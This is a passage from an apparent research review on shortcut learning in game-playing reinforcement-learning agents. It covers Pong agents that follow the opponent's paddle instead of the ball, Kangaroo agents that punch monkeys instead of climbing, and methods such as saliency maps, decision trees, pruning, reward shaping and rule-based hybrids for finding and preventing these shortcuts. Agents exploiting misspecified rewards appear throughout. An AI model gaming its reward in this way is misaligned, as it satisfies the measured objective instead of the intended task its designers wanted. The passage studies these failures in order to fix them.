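| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54, 9 of 13 agents |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
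| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13, 4 of 4 agents |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46, 4 of 4 agents |

The cautious networks usually completed the new tracks, so the original reward was at least partly responsible for the crashes. But low speed can't fully explain their success, because agents trained on Aalborg drove faster than the program on all three tracks in their group without crashing. Perhaps the new reward taught them where to slow down, not just to drive slowly.

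The success rates also exclude networks that did not learn to complete their training track. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues tested only these networks on new tracks. If the excluded networks count as failures, the success rate on each new track is about a third or lower. The program results come from three runs, all of which generalised.

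The two-way design is missing one combination, because nobody trained the program with the cautious reward. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that programs would stop generalising if they could optimise the original reward as well as networks do. Testing that would require a better method of searching for programs.

In KAREL, a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. In the earlier study, programs from a system called LEAPS could check only the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether the cell in front was clear. One of the networks received the entire grid as input, while another received only the local view but used an LSTM, a type of network with memory.

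Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, fully connected network the local view plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot on a staircase can have the same surroundings going up as going down. They trained it on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested it on grids of 100 by 100. Each entry shows the average return on the small grid, then on the large one, out of a maximum of 1.

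| Task | LEAPS program, local view | Convolutional network, whole grid | LSTM, local view | Simple network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
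| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two others. In *Maze*, a local view suits a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can learn responses to particular layouts. Rajabpour and colleagues argue more generally that fewer inputs leave fewer misleading correlations to learn, though they didn't test which cues the larger networks had used. The same reasoning applies to removing the opponent from a *Pong* agent's inputs.

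The LSTM's results show that the local view wasn't enough by itself. The successful agent combined it with a simpler network and the last action, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. It may also have helped that Rajabpour and colleagues searched over many settings for their network and, in three of the tasks, trained it from every possible placement of the robot and goal. They took the LEAPS, convolutional and LSTM results directly from the earlier study.

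*Harvester* is the exception. No agent generalised, and the convolutional network that saw the whole grid did best on the small version. Restricting the input can therefore remove information useful for the task, even if it doesn't reduce generalisation.

In the PARKING task, a car has to get out of a space between two parked cars. The gap was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The program was a state machine that alternated between moves such as "forward and left" and "back and right" until the way was clear. The neural policy was a small network trained with DQN. Rajabpour and colleagues tested every agent from 100 starting positions.

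| Measure | Program, training gaps | Program, narrower gaps | DQN, training gaps | DQN, narrower gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of starting positions solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |
| Share of agents that solved all 100 | 6% | 6% | 40% | 0% |

The program's performance dropped less than the neural network's, but it solved slightly fewer of the narrow spaces on average. The SCoBots present the same difficulty, since their small losses on Atari partly reflected low starting scores. The program did better on the stricter measure of solving every test position, which two of 30 state machines did and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues couldn't find a neural policy that reliably transferred what it had learned. They had also added a reward to the task, which had none, so the two methods weren't optimising quite the same thing.

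### A harder test for networks

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that common benchmarks are too easy to reveal programs' advantage in generalisation, because a network can solve them without any of the data structures that make programs powerful. They propose tasks that require a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn. Programs also have other benefits, since people can often read them, check them and reuse their parts.

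*SparseMaze* is a maze with wider corridors and fewer walls. An agent in an ordinary maze can follow a wall without remembering anything, but this doesn't work well when walls are scarce, so the agent has to keep track of where it has been to search systematically. Neural agents with a memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 on 20 by 20 grids and 0.11 on 100 by 100 grids. FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs, produced a program that scored 1.00 on both. The program uses breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores the nearest cells first and stores the rest in a queue.

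However, this comparison breaks the rule that Rajabpour and colleagues recommend. The instructions to FunSearch gave it access to the complete map of walls, the robot's coordinates and the position of the goal. The program plans its entire route from this map before the robot moves, but Rajabpour and colleagues introduce the task as one in which the agent senses only the cells around it. They acknowledge that breadth-first search needs to jump between distant cells, which a robot can't do as it explores.

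The language model's training text presumably also included many examples of breadth-first search, while the neural agents were trained from scratch. The perfect score comes from one run of FunSearch, and the neural average comes from 30 runs. To isolate the effect of the policy's form, one could give a network the same map, or limit the program to what the robot can sense and make the robot walk back to each unexplored corridor.

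## Finding shortcuts by inspecting the policy

A programmer can read FunSearch's maze program and see which inputs it depends on. Neural networks are not as readable, so researchers studying pixel agents often use an importance map, a picture showing which parts of the input most affect a network's output. Many papers call it a saliency map. Researchers hope the map will reveal a shortcut before they have to guess which part of the game to change.

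### How importance maps work

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a simple method for Atari agents. It blurs a small patch of the screen around pixel (i, j), leaves the rest sharp, and compares the network's outputs for the two pictures. The importance of the patch is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

where I is the original screen, I′ is the partly blurred one, and z is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Repeating this every five pixels gives a map of the whole screen. If the patch contains the ball, the blur smears it out, so S measures how much the output depends on seeing the ball clearly. Other methods use the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, or work backwards through the network and divide the output among the inputs.

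Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can expose a shortcut by planting one themselves. They trained networks to imitate an expert agent and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, which encoded the expert's most likely move. A control group trained with random hints. Both groups played at human level or better, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps showed the difference clearly, because only the first group depended on the hints.

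The maps also helped 31 students compare two *Breakout* agents. After watching ordinary videos, 48% thought the agent using the hints had the more robust strategy, and 35% chose the control agent. With maps added to the videos, 26% chose the agent using the hints and 58% chose the control agent.

This was an easy case because hint pixels have no proper use in the game, so any sign of them on the map reveals the shortcut.

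### Why the maps misled in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues made maps of the parts of the screen that mattered to pixel agents trained with PPO and DQN to play Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play because watching the opponent's paddle helps in aiming shots. Yet the agents failed when the opponent was invisible. Blüml and colleagues write that such maps help identify the decisive parts of the screen but don't explain the agent's reasoning.

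S gives the size of the change in the output but not its direction, because the change is squared. Suppose one agent heads for a point halfway between the ball and the opponent, while another heads for the ball and uses the opponent's position only to decide which edge of its paddle to hit the ball with. Blurring the ball or either paddle changes the output of both agents, so both maps highlight the same three objects, even though only the first agent has learned the shortcut.

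Concluding that an agent ignores whatever the map leaves dark is just as risky. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat its opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's predictability. That may be right, but the agent's network had a memory, and the blur used to make the map affected only the current frame. The agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, so blurring the ball now would have little effect. Sending the ball on an unexpected path would help decide between these explanations.

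### Testing the explanations that maps suggest

Researchers have seldom run such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on importance maps. Only three of those claims were accompanied by further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using agents trained with A2C. They worked with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games whose state researchers can edit. If researchers shift a wall of bricks sideways, the result still looks like part of the game, whereas the game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may mean little.

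| What the map suggested | Change to the game | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Breakout* agent aims at tunnels in the wall of bricks | Shift the bricks sideways, in one test with the ball and paddle moved too | The tunnel stays highlighted wherever it is | The highlighting depended on the tunnel's location |
| The *Amidar* agent uses the displayed score to follow a familiar route | Fix the score, count it down, reset it or randomise it | Highlighting and reward change together | Rewards fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed |
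| The *Amidar* agent watches for enemies close to it | Move highlighted enemies closer or farther away | Closer enemies stand out more | Distance had almost no effect |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. The *Amidar* score is a partial success for the maps, though. The displayed score contains no information about where a player should go, yet changing it harmed the agent's performance. *Amidar* is deterministic, so an agent can learn which move usually comes next at each score. The map correctly highlighted a misleading cue that the agent relied on, but it didn't show which changes to the score would do the most damage.

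We learn more about the maps than about the agents from the other two tests, because Atrey and colleagues measured the highlighting but not where the agent sent the ball or how well it dodged enemies. An agent might avoid enemies well even if the map doesn't get brighter as they approach.

### Newer work on importance maps

Beylier and colleagues turned the maps into measurements they could compare across many agents. They added up the importance of each object's pixels and averaged the result over 50 screens to get that object's share of the total.

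In *Breakout*, agents trained with all four algorithms soon shifted their attention from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The attention profiles therefore matched the pattern of failures, which a general sensitivity to unfamiliar colours can't explain.

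All these agents had the same network design, so the algorithm evidently can matter, at least together with its usual settings. One such setting is the size of the store of past play from which DQN learns. With large stores, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller stores coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents per setting. The DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested coped well with red bricks, so DQN doesn't always produce this weakness. The choice of colour or the training settings may explain the difference.

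Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents trained on it still gave the useless ball some importance. In trials where they could reach either ball but not both, they sometimes went for the useless one.

The method requires someone to list the objects in advance, and it can miss relations such as distances and speeds. Missing distances is a serious problem in Pong, where the explanation needs to show which distance the agent is trying to reduce.

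Researchers have to check saliency maps against behaviour because nobody knows the true reasons for a network's actions. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a copy of the Atari console against which maps can be checked directly, because every step is known and gradients can flow from the joystick to the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the cannon. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number, so a tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't change it. A gradient that smooths over neighbouring positions correctly identified the cannon. Maier and colleagues haven't yet applied this to a learned agent, but the example shows that an input with zero measured importance can still have an effect.

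### Reading a decision tree

Unlike a map, a decision tree shows how the agent uses each quantity. A person can read the tree for one state by starting at the top and following the result of each test down to an action.

This example is modelled on the Pong tree that relied on the distance between the paddles, but the tests and numbers are invented. Positions are measured down from the top of the screen. The agent's paddle is at 100, the ball is at 130 and the opponent's paddle is at 126.

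| Test on the path | Quantity used | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ball coming towards the agent? | Ball's horizontal velocity | 4 pixels per frame | Yes |
| Is the opponent more than 8 pixels below the agent? | Vertical distance between the paddles | 26 pixels | Yes |
| Is the agent's paddle above position 180? | Agent's own position | 100 | Yes |

The tree then selects "down", which is the right move. But none of the tests uses the ball's vertical position. If the ball were at 60 and nothing else changed, all three answers would still be yes, and the agent would move away from the ball. If the opponent were at 90 and the ball still at 130, the second answer would change and the agent would take a different branch. A reader can work out both results without running the game.

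A single path covers only the states that give the same answers to its tests, and other branches may use the ball's position. To measure how much the whole policy relies on the opponent, researchers could record the path at every step of many games and count how often it tests the opponent's position but not the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues show the path for only one Pong state, so they needed their experiments with a hidden and a frozen opponent to show that the problem was widespread.

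### When the tree differs from the network

VIPER, the algorithm that copies a neural network into a SCoBot's tree, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, VIPER works in rounds. The latest tree plays some games, and VIPER labels the states it reaches with the actions that the network would have chosen. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and draws a training set from them, giving each state s the weight

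l(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the state's value and the value of the worst action in that state. VIPER fits a new tree to the training set in each round and keeps the best one at the end.

This copying can introduce the Pong shortcut. The opponent follows the ball so closely that a tree that tests the opponent's position can imitate a network that uses the ball's position, or vice versa, with hardly any errors. Tiny differences in fit may determine which cue the tree uses. Reading the tree reliably shows what the tree does, but the network might have used the other cue.

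Copying a policy into a tree can also lower its score. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of policies at the end of training with the scores of the versions that people would read or use. They report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 count as large. They distilled their trees with a simpler relative of VIPER that does about as well as VIPER when the trees are small, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). Their own method, SYMPOL, trains a tree directly. In the *Pendulum* task, scores closer to zero are better.

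| Policy | Cohen's d, all tasks | Average number of nodes | Score on *Pendulum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | 3.45 | 60 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, up to 8 levels | 2.53 | 292 | −854 |
| SYMPOL tree | −0.02 | 51 | −323 |
| Neural network | 0.31 | – | −191 |

The larger distilled trees lose less but are harder to read. VIPER's trees can have 1,000 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules that led to an action, but a person can't follow a deep tree unaided.

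A tree can score about as well as the network it copies without being faithful to it. A better check would be to compare their actions in states where the suspected cues disagree.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent's policy into a tree that serves as a readable stand-in. A SCoBot's tree is an even weaker guide to a pixel agent, because it wasn't distilled from that agent. It gave Delfosse and colleagues good reason to suspect that pixel agents follow the opponent too, but confirming this required changing the game. The suspicion would have been mostly wrong for the C51 agents that coped well with a frozen opponent.

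### Trees that learn from reward

SYMPOL avoids copying because PPO adjusts the tree itself. Training starts with a full tree of 127 tests and 128 possible outcomes. Each test compares one feature x with a threshold τ by computing

round(σ(x − τ))

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The result is 1 if the feature exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Rounding has no useful gradient, so SYMPOL skips it when it calculates how to adjust the tree, but keeps it when the tree acts. The tree that people read is therefore exactly the one that earned the reward. This can still cost performance. On a task that involves landing a spacecraft, SYMPOL scored −57 and a neural network scored 241.

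Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to find a shortcut in *DistShift*, a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. The lava and the goal never moved during training. The agent solved the task, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. This rule did not depend on the goal's position, so Marton and colleagues predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed. It got stuck when they moved the goal and lava. Neural networks failed in the same way, but their policies had not revealed the problem beforehand.

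Marton and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but "shortcut" seems the better word for an agent that just gets stuck. *DistShift* is a tiny environment designed to expose this kind of failure. The example shows that reading a tree can predict a failure, but not how often that would work in a game as complex as *Seaquest*.

### From a suspicion to a test

Maps and trees are most useful for deciding what to change in the game. A sensible order of work is:

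1. Inspect the policy and write down a claim that could prove false. Atrey and colleagues recommend naming the highlighted feature, what the agent has learned from it and the behaviour that should result. For Pong, the claim could be that the agent estimates the ball's position from the opponent's paddle and so moves level with the opponent.
2. Change that cue alone, preferably in the game's state, and leave everything that the intended rule needs. This can be difficult. Moving the player's character, for example, also changes its distance from every other object.
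3. Make a change of similar size to something the agent shouldn't need, as Beylier and colleagues did with the wall and score display.
4. Measure the predicted behaviour as well as the score, in several separately trained agents. In Pong, that means recording where the paddle goes, because an agent can also miss the ball for other reasons.

If the behaviour doesn't change as predicted, the claim is probably wrong, even if the map looked convincing. Inspection isn't always necessary, since Neuwirth and Riley found the Pong shortcut just by changing how the opponent moved. But Pong has only three moving objects, and in a game with dozens, a map or a tree can save researchers from testing each one.

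## Preventing shortcuts by editing inputs, rewards and rules

Once a test shows which cue an agent relies on, designers can hide that cue, reward behaviour that depends on the right one, or write part of the policy themselves. Researchers have tried all three, often in combination, but have tested only some of the resulting agents on changed games. A better score on the original game doesn't show that the agent has stopped using a shortcut.

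### Removing a cue from the input

In concept pruning, an expert deletes something from what the policy may read and then trains the agent without it. This is easy with SCoBots because everything their policies read has a name. Delfosse and colleagues describe four kinds of deletion, with examples from Pong:

1. Objects or their properties, such as the displayed scores or the colours.
2. Whole relations, such as the function that turns an object's colour values into a colour name.
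3. A relation between particular objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles.
4. Actions that do nothing useful in the game.

To prevent the Pong shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the input altogether. If only the distance between the paddles were deleted, a network could still work it out using the opponent's coordinates and learn to follow the opponent.

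The pruned agents could play both normal Pong, where they averaged 17.5 points, about as many as unpruned agents, and the version with an invisible opponent. But they don't know where the opponent is when they shoot, so they can't aim at the gap it leaves. They also can't use its paddle to infer the ball's position when they lose sight of the ball. The missing information makes no difference against the Atari opponent, but it would probably matter against a player who could return steep shots.

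Pruning can also remove useful information. In *Boxing*, the SCoBots with hand-picked inputs scored 69.0, while those with all inputs scored 97.1. The expert had deleted the boxers' previous positions and speeds, so the agent could no longer detect how its opponent was moving. But in *Seaquest*, the agents with hand-picked inputs scored 2,411, while those with all inputs scored 1,055. Shorter inputs also cut the average training time from about twelve and a half hours to seven and a half. The object masks described earlier are a cruder form of pruning for networks that take images as input, since they delete the background but keep every object, including the opponent.

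### Adding a reward for the intended behaviour

The named relations can also serve as a source of extra reward. Delfosse and colleagues add the following term to the game's own reward:

R_exp = Σ α_g · g

Each g is the current value of a relation, such as the distance between two objects. The expert chooses a positive weight α_g to reward large values of g or a negative one to penalise them.

In Pong, they rewarded the agent for keeping the vertical distance between its paddle and the ball small. Unlike the ordinary reward, this one clearly distinguishes tracking the ball from tracking the opponent. If each pixel of distance reduced the reward by one unit per frame, the ball-tracker in the earlier six-frame example would lose 8 units and the opponent-tracker 24.

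The extra reward also helped beginners, which won a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained with this reward don't rely on the opponent, but they give no scores to support this. The reward's weight needs to be chosen with some care, because the reward favours a centred paddle, while the agent needs to hit the ball with the paddle's edge to win points.

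*Kangaroo* needed a different kind of repair. Punching monkeys pays better than climbing to the joey, so agents stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues describe their extra reward as based on the distance to the joey, but their code is more specific:

r = ±Δx + Δh/5

Here Δx is the agent's movement to the right and Δh its movement upwards, both in pixels. The sign alternates between floors, starting positive on the lowest, to match the route from ladder to ladder. SCoBots completed the level every time with this reward, while pixel agents and SCoBots without guidance never completed it.

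Like the cautious driving reward discussed earlier, this repairs a badly specified reward. The penalty for unnecessary tool calls and the Pong reward instead discourage reliance on a spurious cue.

The new reward could even create a shortcut. The ladders never move during training, so an agent can earn the bonus by learning to go right on the first floor and left on the second, without looking for a ladder. JAXtari can mirror the ladders, which would show whether an agent relies on such a rule. Delfosse and colleagues tested these agents only on the original *Kangaroo*. The later comparison on changed games can't show whether they learned the rule, because its SCoBots scored zero even on the original.

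An added reward can teach an agent unintended behavior, as Delfosse and colleagues found with *Skiing*. The game rewards skiers for passing between pairs of flags, but only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for being close to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for downhill speed. The final agents scored −6,530, compared with −4,336 for human players and −17,098 for random play. Pixel agents and unguided SCoBots did worse than random play, at about −23,000.

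One way to avoid this problem is to reward the change in distance to the target instead of the distance itself. Over an approach, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so an agent can't collect more by waiting near the target. The *Kangaroo* reward has this property on each floor, since every step back loses as much reward as the step forward earned.

### Pretraining with logical options

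A reward for each pixel of progress is tedious to design for a long task. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, divide the task into parts instead. An option is a small policy for one part, such as climbing or dodging coconuts. The method has four steps:

1. Experts list the options for a game, and PPO trains each one in a modified copy with its own reward. For climbing in *Kangaroo*, the copy has no coconuts and the agent earns 20 points for reaching certain positions.
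2. Logical rules choose an option from the list of objects. In *Seaquest*, for example, the submarine goes up for air if its oxygen is low, it has collected at least one diver and no enemy is above it.
3. A pixel network trains alongside the rules. A gate mixes their action probabilities, π = β_L π_L + β_N π_N, where the two weights add up to 1.
4. The researchers discard the rules, options and gate, and the network continues training on the ordinary game reward.

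The DQN and C51 networks learn from recorded games played using the rules and options. The table shows average scores in *Kangaroo* and how often the agents reached the top floor, where the joey is.

| Agent | Score | Reached the top floor |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% |
| PPO with pixels and object data | 14,247 | 0% |
| Rules and options alone | 2,238 | 30% |
| Rules, options and PPO network together | 5,351 | 50% |
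| PPO network after pretraining and further training | 131,842 | Not reported |
| DQN | 14,822 | 0% |
| DQN after pretraining | 114,665 | 100% |
| C51 | 13,854 | 0% |
| C51 after pretraining | 8,193 | 100% |

Adding object data to the pixels didn't make PPO climb, so the agents evidently didn't lack information about the ladders. Pretraining did make agents climb, but Ye and colleagues don't report whether the PPO network still climbed after its further training, when it could again earn easy points from the monkeys.

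The scores also make it doubtful that punching scores more than climbing. The pretrained DQN agent always reached the top floor and scored almost eight times as much as the ordinary one. Practised punching may score more than clumsy climbing but much less than skilled climbing. The punching agents would then be stuck with a mediocre strategy because they never got good enough at climbing. But the C51 agents also learned to climb, and their score fell. In this setup the game also returns to the first level whenever a level ends, which may change the value of a rescue. Whether or not punching scores more, the problem is in the reward or in exploration rather than in a misleading cue.

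In *Seaquest*, pretraining lowered the PPO network's score from 3,247 to 1,802, and further training raised it to 4,759. Part of that gain may come from the additional training, since the options also had their own training runs.

Ye and colleagues used modified games only to train the options. They tested the finished agents on the original games and on versions with continuous joystick movements, where the hybrid agent scored 84,665 in *Kangaroo* and PPO scored 1,785. It is unknown how these agents would perform with moved ladders or missing monkeys.

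### Mixing rules with a network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, keep the rules in the finished agent. A network reads the pixels and handles quick reactions, while logical rules read the objects and handle tasks such as finding a route. The agent's policy is

π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_logic

A second set of rules determines β. In *Kangaroo*, these rules give the network more weight when a monkey or coconut is close, and give the first set of rules more weight when nothing is around.

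Each condition in a rule has a truth score between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "the player and the ladder are on the same floor", 0.3 for "the player is on the ladder" and 0.8 for "the player is left of the ladder". The rule for going up requires the first two conditions, so its score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The rule for going right requires the first and third, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If these are the only two actions, the logical part chooses "right" with a probability of about 61%. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the weight of each rule together with the network. An extra term in the training objective penalizes values of β near 0 or 1, where the agent would use only its network or only its rules.

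Shindo and colleagues tested agents on changed games, removing the enemies from *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* and the barrels from *Donkey Kong*, and moving the ladders in *Kangaroo*. PPO scored zero on all three games, while BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263 points over ten seeds.

BlendRL can still earn points in these tests, but not many. On the original *Kangaroo*, Shindo and colleagues report 474% of human level, or about 14,200 points with the usual reference scores, so a score of 187 is about 99% lower. Much of that drop must be due to the missing monkeys, which were worth points, so the score is a poor measure here. Still, the beginners in the human study averaged 2,431 points without monkeys or coconuts. The paper also gives only a single *Kangaroo* average, so it is unclear how the agent did with moved ladders.

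PPO's scores of zero provide little evidence about shortcuts, because in *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong* it fails to find the way up even when it trains on the easier versions. BlendRL doesn't have to find the way up, because its rules already include walking to the ladder and climbing it. The test therefore supports the modest conclusion that a route expressed in terms of ladders still works when other things change.

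The size of BlendRL's advantage on the original games is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the BlendRL paper, measured 1,482 points for BlendRL in *Kangaroo* and 117 in *Seaquest*, far below PPO in both games. Neither paper explains why the two sets of results differ.

### Repairing rules after a failure

Rules written in advance will be incomplete, so someone has to correct them when the agent fails. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, hand this job to a language model. The policy is a knowledge base, a structured file of facts, conditions, rules and goals, which an ordinary program executes. The language model works only between rounds of play and never chooses an action itself. Each round goes as follows:

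1. The program plays a set of tasks and records which rule fired at each step.
2. The language model reads the failures, decides which part of the knowledge base is at fault and proposes one small edit.
3. A checker rejects edits with the wrong format or with references to things that don't exist.
4. The program plays again with the edited file. It keeps the edit only if

S_focus(new) > S_focus(old) and S_protect(new) ≥ S_protect(old)

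S_focus is the success rate on the kind of task that failed, and S_protect is the success rate on tasks the agent should keep solving. If S_focus stays the same, an edit can also pass by improving a secondary measure chosen beforehand, such as the number of invalid actions.

In one case, the agent carried an object to a closed cabinet and repeatedly tried to put it inside. The fix was a rule to open a closed container before putting anything in it.

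Cao and colleagues tested the method mainly on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With no rules, the agent solved none of the 134 tasks. It solved 41 after GPT-5.5 added eight rules for moving objects, 59 after two more for using lamps, and all 134 after another three for cleaning, heating and cooling.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the same tasks guided the edits and served as the test. In a run with the weaker GPT-4o as editor, each of the eleven checks used all 134 test games. Cao and colleagues say that 100% means closure on this set of tasks, not open-ended generalisation. They didn't alter the games. Their closest test to this used robot-arm tasks with new starting positions, where the success rate was 98.3%, compared with 98.6% on the training positions.

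Kintsugi would not find the Pong shortcut by itself, because a rule to follow the opponent wins on normal Pong and so there would be no failure to diagnose. It could be useful once someone has discovered the problem. With frozen-opponent games as the focus and normal games as the protected set, it would accept only edits that improve play against the frozen opponent without making normal play worse. How well such a repair generalises would depend on which variations the researchers put in the two sets.

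### Learning the rules of the game

A further possibility is to learn how the game works and let the agent reason from that. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, present COMET, which tries to recover a game's rules as readable equations. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Record the screen, the console's memory and the player's actions. For these experiments, a person played one game of about 8,000 steps.
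2. Detect the objects on each screen.
3. Find the memory cell behind each property. A search over simple formulas might find, for example, that the ball's height on the screen is the value of one cell minus 14.
4. Find out how each of these cells changes. The ball's position might increase by the value of a second cell at every step. That cell then needs an explanation too, and the search continues until no unexplained cells remain.
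5. Ask a language model to name the cells. From the equations, GPT-4o could tell that the second cell held the ball's vertical speed.

An agent with the correct equations would not need the opponent's position to return a ball. If the ball is at height y and horizontal distance d from the agent's paddle, and moves v_x horizontally and v_y vertically per frame, it arrives at height y + v_y · d / v_x, ignoring bounces off the walls.

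But COMET made a mistake much like the agents'. It correctly found both of the ball's speeds, then also used the ball's vertical speed to explain the opponent's movement. The opponent's speed nearly always matches the ball's vertical speed, and equating the two gives a simpler formula than the opponent's real rule, so the search selected it. In *Freeway*, COMET's equations for the cars similarly included a cell that only marks the end of the game, because that cell's value was −1 throughout play.

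Dillies and colleagues caught these errors and proposed two remedies. COMET could change the ball's speed in memory and test whether this directly changes the opponent's movement, or a language model could pick the more sensible rule. The published method included neither. They also didn't train an agent with the extracted models, on original or altered games, so the better decisions mentioned in the title are untested.

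Even a perfect model might not prevent the shortcut if the agent only practises inside it, because the simulated opponent will follow the simulated ball as closely as the real opponent follows the real ball. The reward will be no better at distinguishing reliance on the ball from reliance on the opponent. To avoid the shortcut, the agent has to plan with the model's equations or practise in versions of the model where the opponent behaves differently.

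### Do these methods need someone who already knows the answer?

A common objection is that these methods work only when someone already knows the misleading cue, the right rules or the relevant objects. The table lists what people supplied in each case beyond the game and its reward.

| Method | What people supplied | Tests on changed games |
|---|---|---|
| Concept pruning | Object data and the choice of what to delete | Pong with an invisible opponent |
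| Extra reward in *Kangaroo* | Object data and the route to the joey | None |
| Logical options | Object data, subtasks, rules, rewards and modified training games | None |
| BlendRL | Object data and a strategy in plain English | *Kangaroo*, *Seaquest* and *Donkey Kong* |
| Kintsugi | A description of the environment, its actions and the test tasks | None |
| COMET | Access to the game's memory | No agent trained |

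People supplied the decisive knowledge for the two methods that were tested on changed games, so those tests can't show how well the methods would work without it.

Shindo and colleagues reply that a language model can write the rules, so no expert in logic is necessary. That is true, but their prompts to GPT-4o already contained the strategy, such as going right to the ladder if the player is to its left and on the same level. GPT-4o translated these sentences into logical notation, which saves an expert some work but doesn't replace the expert's knowledge. The prompts did leave out punching, shooting and jumping over barrels, which the network had to learn by itself.

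Kintsugi further supports this reply, because GPT-5.5 worked out its 13 rules from failed games and a description of the environment. GPT-4o could do this only when the description also gave the general form of the strategies, so stronger models apparently need less help. Pong is also so famous that a language model has presumably learned from its training text that a player should watch the ball. It may have learned much less about an unfamiliar task.

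Learned object detectors are the usual answer to the complaint about object data. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using them in place of the console's memory, and the SCoBots that Grandien and colleagues trained on screen images show that this can work, although performance dropped sharply in *Boxing*. But even a perfect detector doesn't help decide which objects the agent should ignore.

The expert doesn't need to know the misleading cue in advance, but must recognise it on seeing it. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agent's inputs only after reading the decision tree of an unpruned SCoBot. Recognising the cue was easy in Pong, but would be harder in a tree with hundreds of branches or a task that nobody understands well.

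A program could do the pruning instead, by deleting each object in turn, retraining the agent and keeping the deletion if the score holds up. This would catch many harmful deletions, such as the one in *Boxing*. In *Pong*, the score would hold up without the opponent, but it might also hold up without the ball, since following the opponent works almost as well. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes between what a system can learn from data and what must come from interventions or domain knowledge. The choice between ball and opponent belongs to the second group. A person who knows the game can make it, or an experiment in which the opponent stops following the ball can settle it.

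## Preventing shortcuts by varying the training environment

Testing a Pong agent against an opponent that stops following the ball can reveal a shortcut. If training includes such games, an agent that relies on the opponent loses points, which pushes it towards another rule. This method needs no object list or hand-written strategy, but the shortcut must lead to the wrong action often enough for the lost points to affect what the agent learns.

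### How much the wrong cue costs

Let α be the share of training episodes in which the cue and the right action disagree, and C the return that an agent loses in such an episode by following the cue. If following the cue costs nothing in the other episodes, the average loss is

L = αC

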